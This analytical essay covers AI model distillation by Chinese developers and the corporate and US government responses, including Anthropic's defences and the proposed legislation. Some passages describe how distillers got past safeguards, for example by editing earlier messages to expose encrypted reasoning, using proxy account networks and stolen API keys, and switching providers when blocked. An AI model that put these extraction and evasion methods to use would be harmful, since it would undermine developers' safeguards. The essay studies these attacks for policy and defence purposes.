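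The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its leading model. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3. The agencies may have intelligence that he lacks, but they have not published it. These disagreements make the advisory an unreliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot of distilling American models.

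### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported in November that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

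A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team could pay for one expensive query and use the answer to a hard problem repeatedly to train its own models. This fits the view that distillation saves computing power. But the published examples are small, and they involve OpenAI's models rather than the Claude campaigns that Anthropic described. Government documents in the review encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

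An earlier Reuters review, in August, of more than 80 papers and patent applications found several institutions with military links using American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* notes that such papers appear one to two years after the work. They therefore describe experiments on the American models of 2023 and 2024. The papers are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they cannot show how much it contributes to the best Chinese models today.

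Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had contributed to narrowing the US lead. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Late in 2026, Chinese developers began to face stronger defences against distillation at Anthropic and OpenAI and, at almost the same time, tighter US chip controls. The controls had covered the sale of chips but not remote use, so Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in third countries until the US Commerce Department closed that gap.

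The Commerce Department announced the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain them.

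If the estimate of less than a day is roughly right, fine-tuning on extracted answers would fit easily under the 750-chip threshold. Pretraining V3 on the same number of chips would take about five months, and the newest Chinese models are much larger. The rule therefore limits the work before and after distillation more than distillation itself.

Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when the story appeared, so it can explain little of the missed date. The same person thought the rule could push the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027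 or later.

Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. The US agencies linked the same model to distillation, and the two claims could both be true.

Moonshot has also begun distilling Google and Meta models because Anthropic and OpenAI are shutting it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that the company still finds distillation worthwhile, and that defences at two developers may only lead it to distil other developers' models.

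These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and the longest delays are forecasts. They are still the best available evidence of what happens when Chinese developers lose access to American models. So far, the only delay that anyone has linked to the defences lasted at least several weeks and had several causes. Insiders expect the loss of foreign chips to cause delays of months.

### The case that distillation is one factor among several

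Many engineers and analysts accept that distillation helps Chinese developers but doubt that it explains their success. Lambert mainly argues that the hardest work comes after the student has learned from the teacher's answers, when a developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation should matter less as this later work contributes more to a model's final performance. The best teacher is also often a smaller model rather than the strongest one available. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters an area where it has little data of its own, such as a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

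*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes answers from leading models as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set the labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of data. Z.AI and Moonshot are independent developers, so the November reports fit this prediction so far.

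Toner told the senators that several other factors were at least as important as distillation. She listed innovation by Chinese engineers and other ways of obtaining American technology, including hacking and recruiting or planting insiders. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main factor but said public information did not settle the question.

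Some critics add that a student model cannot overtake its teacher. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. If so, distillation could narrow the American lead but never reverse it. Lambert thinks students usually cannot overtake their teachers, but that there are exceptions. Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling internal versions of Opus into it. Reinforcement learning after distillation can also improve a student beyond what it copied.

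The main weakness of the sceptical case is that Lambert's February analysis, Toner's testimony and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* all came before Anthropic reported 190 million exchanges and the extraction of Claude's hidden reasoning. Lambert's dismissal of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, for example, does not automatically apply to the 12.1 million that Anthropic counted in two weeks of July.

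Chinese ingenuity alone is not a complete explanation either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with few chips are unlikely to innovate much faster than those with many, since testing new ideas also takes computing power. They can still copy other developers' innovations, through distillation but also through published research and staff who change employers.

### How large the gap is

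Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, tracked the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) gives these approximate figures:

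| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| 2026 (Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3) | 5 |

The timing casts some doubt on distillation as the main cause. Most of the narrowing came before January 2025, while the US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then tripled during 2025, when the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and faster American progress may have hidden the benefits of distillation in 2025. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark results cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

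## What companies and governments have done about it

When Anthropic called for coordinated action in February, it was already sharing with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities technical indicators that help them recognise the same operator. In a June letter to senators, it asked the government to share threat intelligence and penalise offending companies. US security agencies suggested altering the answers suspected distillers receive, and members of Congress proposed a public list of offenders.

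### Anthropic's defences

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because proxy services quickly replace them. Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to the same proxy network, tries to find out which company is behind them, and acts against the whole group. In February, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most. It can now demand proof of identity from any account that shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

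Anthropic also uses classifiers, models trained to sort requests, to detect extraction attempts. When it is confident that a request belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the request and bans the accounts involved. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, relays Anthropic's claim that the current system is about as robust as its safeguards against helping to develop biological weapons.

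Other defences make the exchanges less useful to distillers. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, so a saved exchange contains less for a student model to imitate. Anthropic has also restricted changes to earlier messages in a conversation. During a long task, a customer's software sends Claude's previous reasoning back, encrypted, with each new request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found that they could expose this reasoning by editing the messages before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed.

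This restriction applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Opus 5.5 and three other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. A distiller with API keys stolen from older accounts can therefore still edit conversations on Opus 5.5, though the classifiers may catch the attempt.

On some models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can send it back to Claude. A distiller whose account is banned therefore can't reuse that reasoning from a new account. The visible text of a saved exchange remains usable, so this restriction does little against companies that buy logs of ordinary answers.

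Anthropic has also tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Since 24 September, it has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, so an experiment like the one with twelve thousand test requests, most of which failed, would now cost more.

### How well the defences work

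On 12 October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. This estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens they extract, which is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting.

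The reduction is large but hard to verify. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so it can't distinguish a campaign that now evades detection from one that has stopped. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which a source in The Business Times partly blamed on stronger safeguards, gives the claim some support. But even a 90 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns together.

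Anthropic also measured how much summarising reasoning traces reduces the benefit of distillation. According to 许, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 percent. The report does not give the student's score before distillation, so the share of the benefit that summarising removed is unknown. If the student started at 60 percent, for example, the full traces added 20.4 points and the summaries 11.8, so summarising removed less than half the gain.

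Later reinforcement learning may recover much of the rest, as it did for the small mathematics models that Javaheri and colleagues trained on summaries. Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning, so a test that stops after distillation will tend to overstate how much a defence protects in the long run.

The defences also cause problems for legitimate customers. Many programs shorten long conversations, insert reminders, or change the tools available to the model partway through a task, and any of these changes can now cause an error. Developers can avoid the error by letting the API discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then has to work without it, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic has built replacements for common edits, though developers have to adapt their software to use them. The classifiers also occasionally block a legitimate request,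 and the customer may still have to pay for it.

Anthropic has refused trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, giving up what it calls meaningful revenue. Distillers are paying customers, so a developer that does nothing keeps their money and avoids the engineering work. This makes Anthropic's spending on defences stronger evidence that it takes distillation seriously, and helps explain why other companies may do less.

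### Altering answers for suspected distillers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies look for unusual accounts and usage, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended sharing intelligence across developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which route requests to models from several developers. Finally, they advised companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to reduce what the campaigns gain.

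Altering answers has an advantage over blocking them, because a blocked distiller knows at once that it needs another account. If it receives slightly worse answers instead, it may keep paying for them and train a weaker model. But the same advisory describes Chinese companies using sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. For example, a developer that asks for a repaired median function and runs the result on test lists will discard any answer that fails. Alterations are more likely to go undetected in work that is hard to check automatically, such as legal writing.

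*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes a gentler option: rewriting the reasoning trace so that people can still use it. But in that experiment, the student model trained on the rewritten traces kept most of its performance.

False positives matter more when the developer deliberately makes answers worse without telling the user. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those requests but wrongly flags one in 500 of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from distillers and about 2,000 from legitimate users. More than two-thirds of the altered answers would go to legitimate users, and a hospital or software company might act on one without knowing it had been altered.

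Combining evidence from many requests and accounts would reduce such mistakes, but it would not fully prevent them on proxy services, where students and hobbyists share accounts with distillers. The students and hobbyists are breaking Anthropic's rules by using Claude from China, but they are not training competing models. Blocking is fairer than altering answers, both to them and to wrongly suspected customers, because they can at least see that something has happened. Altering answers is easier to justify when the evidence against a whole account is strong and the requests closely match a known campaign.

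### Sharing information between competitors

A developer that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign spread across several services. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies dividing their requests among providers and switching automatically to another route when one is blocked. If providers shared the signs they use to detect a campaign, the next one targeted could recognise the operator sooner. Anthropic has exchanged information with industry partners but has not publicly described a formal agreement among developers.

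US antitrust law limits such cooperation by prohibiting agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the network addresses used by a fraud ring should carry little legal risk if each developer still decides for itself whom to serve. A joint decision to refuse certain customers, or to forbid all training on outputs, would be harder to defend because the largest developers could use it to keep out small American competitors as well as Chinese ones. The law is less clear on measures between these, such as a shared list of suspected distillers that every member is expected to block.

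A bill in the House of Representatives would have the Commerce Department create a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily report distillation campaigns and networks of fraudulent accounts. Developers could use the channel instead of dealing directly with one another, but the provision creating it does not exempt them from antitrust law if they do share information directly.

Unless companies cooperate, good defences at one can shift distillation to other companies' models, as Zhipu's switch away from Claude Fable and Moonshot's reported turn to Google and Meta models suggest. The 90 to 99 percent reduction that Anthropic reported applies only to Claude, so the total that Chinese companies extract from American models may have fallen by much less. Anthropic published its October account partly to persuade other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to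 adopt similar defences.

### The White House and the Entity List

The White House made its accusations of industrial-scale theft on 23 April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. The security agencies' advisory followed in September. Both documents officially supported the developers' complaints, but neither penalized a company. In mid-October, Zhou found that the executive branch had still not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

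Supporters of tougher action most often mention adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. As of 15 October, the department had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the list over distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still called for such listings a month later.

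One common explanation is that Washington does not want to upset trade relations with Beijing, which threatened countermeasures in September if the US acted against Chinese companies. Critics therefore doubt that any law that leaves the decision to the administration will have much effect. Some in Washington also think companies can deal with much of the problem themselves. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that technical defences could reduce the need for immediate government intervention. His argument would be more convincing if all the leading developers had strong defences.

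A listing would also make it harder for a company to obtain American chips and other controlled goods, but it would not block access to Claude through the API. Companies that already use false identities to get around Anthropic's own ban would be unlikely to stop because they were on an export list. A listing would mainly punish past distillation and deter companies that still depend on American suppliers.

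The November chip rule has already brought some of the same pressure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where a data centre's customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so the government does not have to show that the customer distilled anything. This avoids disputes over evidence, but a Chinese developer cannot escape the rule by stopping distillation.

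### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill aimed directly at distillation is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0. The Senate has a separate bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), dated 5 August.

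As introduced, H.R. 8283 would penalise foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. An attack means extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, in any of three ways:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms of service that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

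Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and coordination, the capabilities they targeted, or how closely they matched another model's development. Anthropic identifies campaigns in a similar way. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to companies barred because of their location. It exempts services that help people in restricted countries access the internet to express themselves freely.

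The State Department would have 180 days to identify the organisations responsible. The consequences would then differ:

| Consequence | Who could face it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers, published for up to five years | Organisations and individuals found to have carried out or directed extraction in the past year | State Department, with other agencies |
| Entity List | Those found to have carried out or enabled extraction after the first assessment, and affiliates at least 50 percent owned | Majority vote of a committee of government agencies |
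| Freezing of property within US reach and a ban on transactions involving it | Organisations found to have carried out extraction or supplied fraudulent accounts | President, acting through the State Department |

The Entity List provision is weaker than it looks because it requires a vote only on extraction that occurs after the assessment is complete. The campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 would not trigger a vote by themselves, and the committee could always vote against a listing. The president could freeze property over earlier campaigns but would not have to. If the main obstacle is reluctance to confront Beijing, the bill would add pressure to act but would not remove that reluctance.

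The bill's definition of an attack has drawn more criticism. Because any one of the three routes is enough, a foreign organisation could meet the definition without using a false account or stolen card. For example, a Canadian university laboratory could qualify as a foreign entity of concern if it openly trained a small model on answers from a developer whose terms forbid all such training. Canada is not a country of concern under the bill, but the definition of a foreign entity of concern includes any foreign organisation that carries out such an attack. An American start-up that did the same would not qualify. Maldonado's objection to basing federal sanctions on private contracts applies here, since a developer could widen what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms.

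The bill excludes training that follows the terms or has the model owner's permission, and it describes authorised distillation as a legitimate research method. But it doesn't protect research the owner would rather prevent, such as a study of how easily others can copy its model. The bill would protect open research better if it required both a breach of terms and some form of deception. It would still cover most of the conduct that Anthropic alleges, although companies that bought saved exchanges from resellers might be harder to reach.

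Tom Uren argues that the proxy market will adapt to enforcement, as it has to previous restrictions. A small reseller with no property in the US has little to lose from an asset freeze and can reopen under another name. Penalties would matter more to large suppliers and to companies such as Alibaba, which do business abroad and cannot easily change their identity. Even if the market survives, higher prices and less reliable access could make large campaigns less attractive.

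Hansen argues that the act would give the US time to develop AI safely by keeping new technology from foreign companies. It could do so only if penalties deterred distillation and distillation contributed substantially to Chinese progress. The act had the House committee's support but had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged its passage. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

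### Restrictions on government use

Congress is also considering limits on which Chinese models the government can use. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027 would require the Defense Department to ban the purchase and use of models from a group of Chinese developers. According to Zhou, the group includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Xiaomi, as well as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which Anthropic did not accuse. The provision was still a proposal in October.

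It would also cover models substantially derived from the restricted ones, including through distillation. An American contractor that fine-tuned an open Qwen model could therefore be barred from supplying it to the military, even if Alibaba's licence permitted the fine-tuning. This would prevent suppliers from making small changes to a restricted model and selling it under a new name. But the contractor might find it hard to prove where a model's training data came from, especially if it bought the data.

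The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would extend restrictions across the federal government. Agencies would have to remove covered models and stop buying software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The bill would reduce US demand for Chinese models and might lead companies that work with the government to avoid them. It would have little effect on distillation, because Chinese developers would still want to use Claude's answers to improve their models for customers in China and elsewhere.
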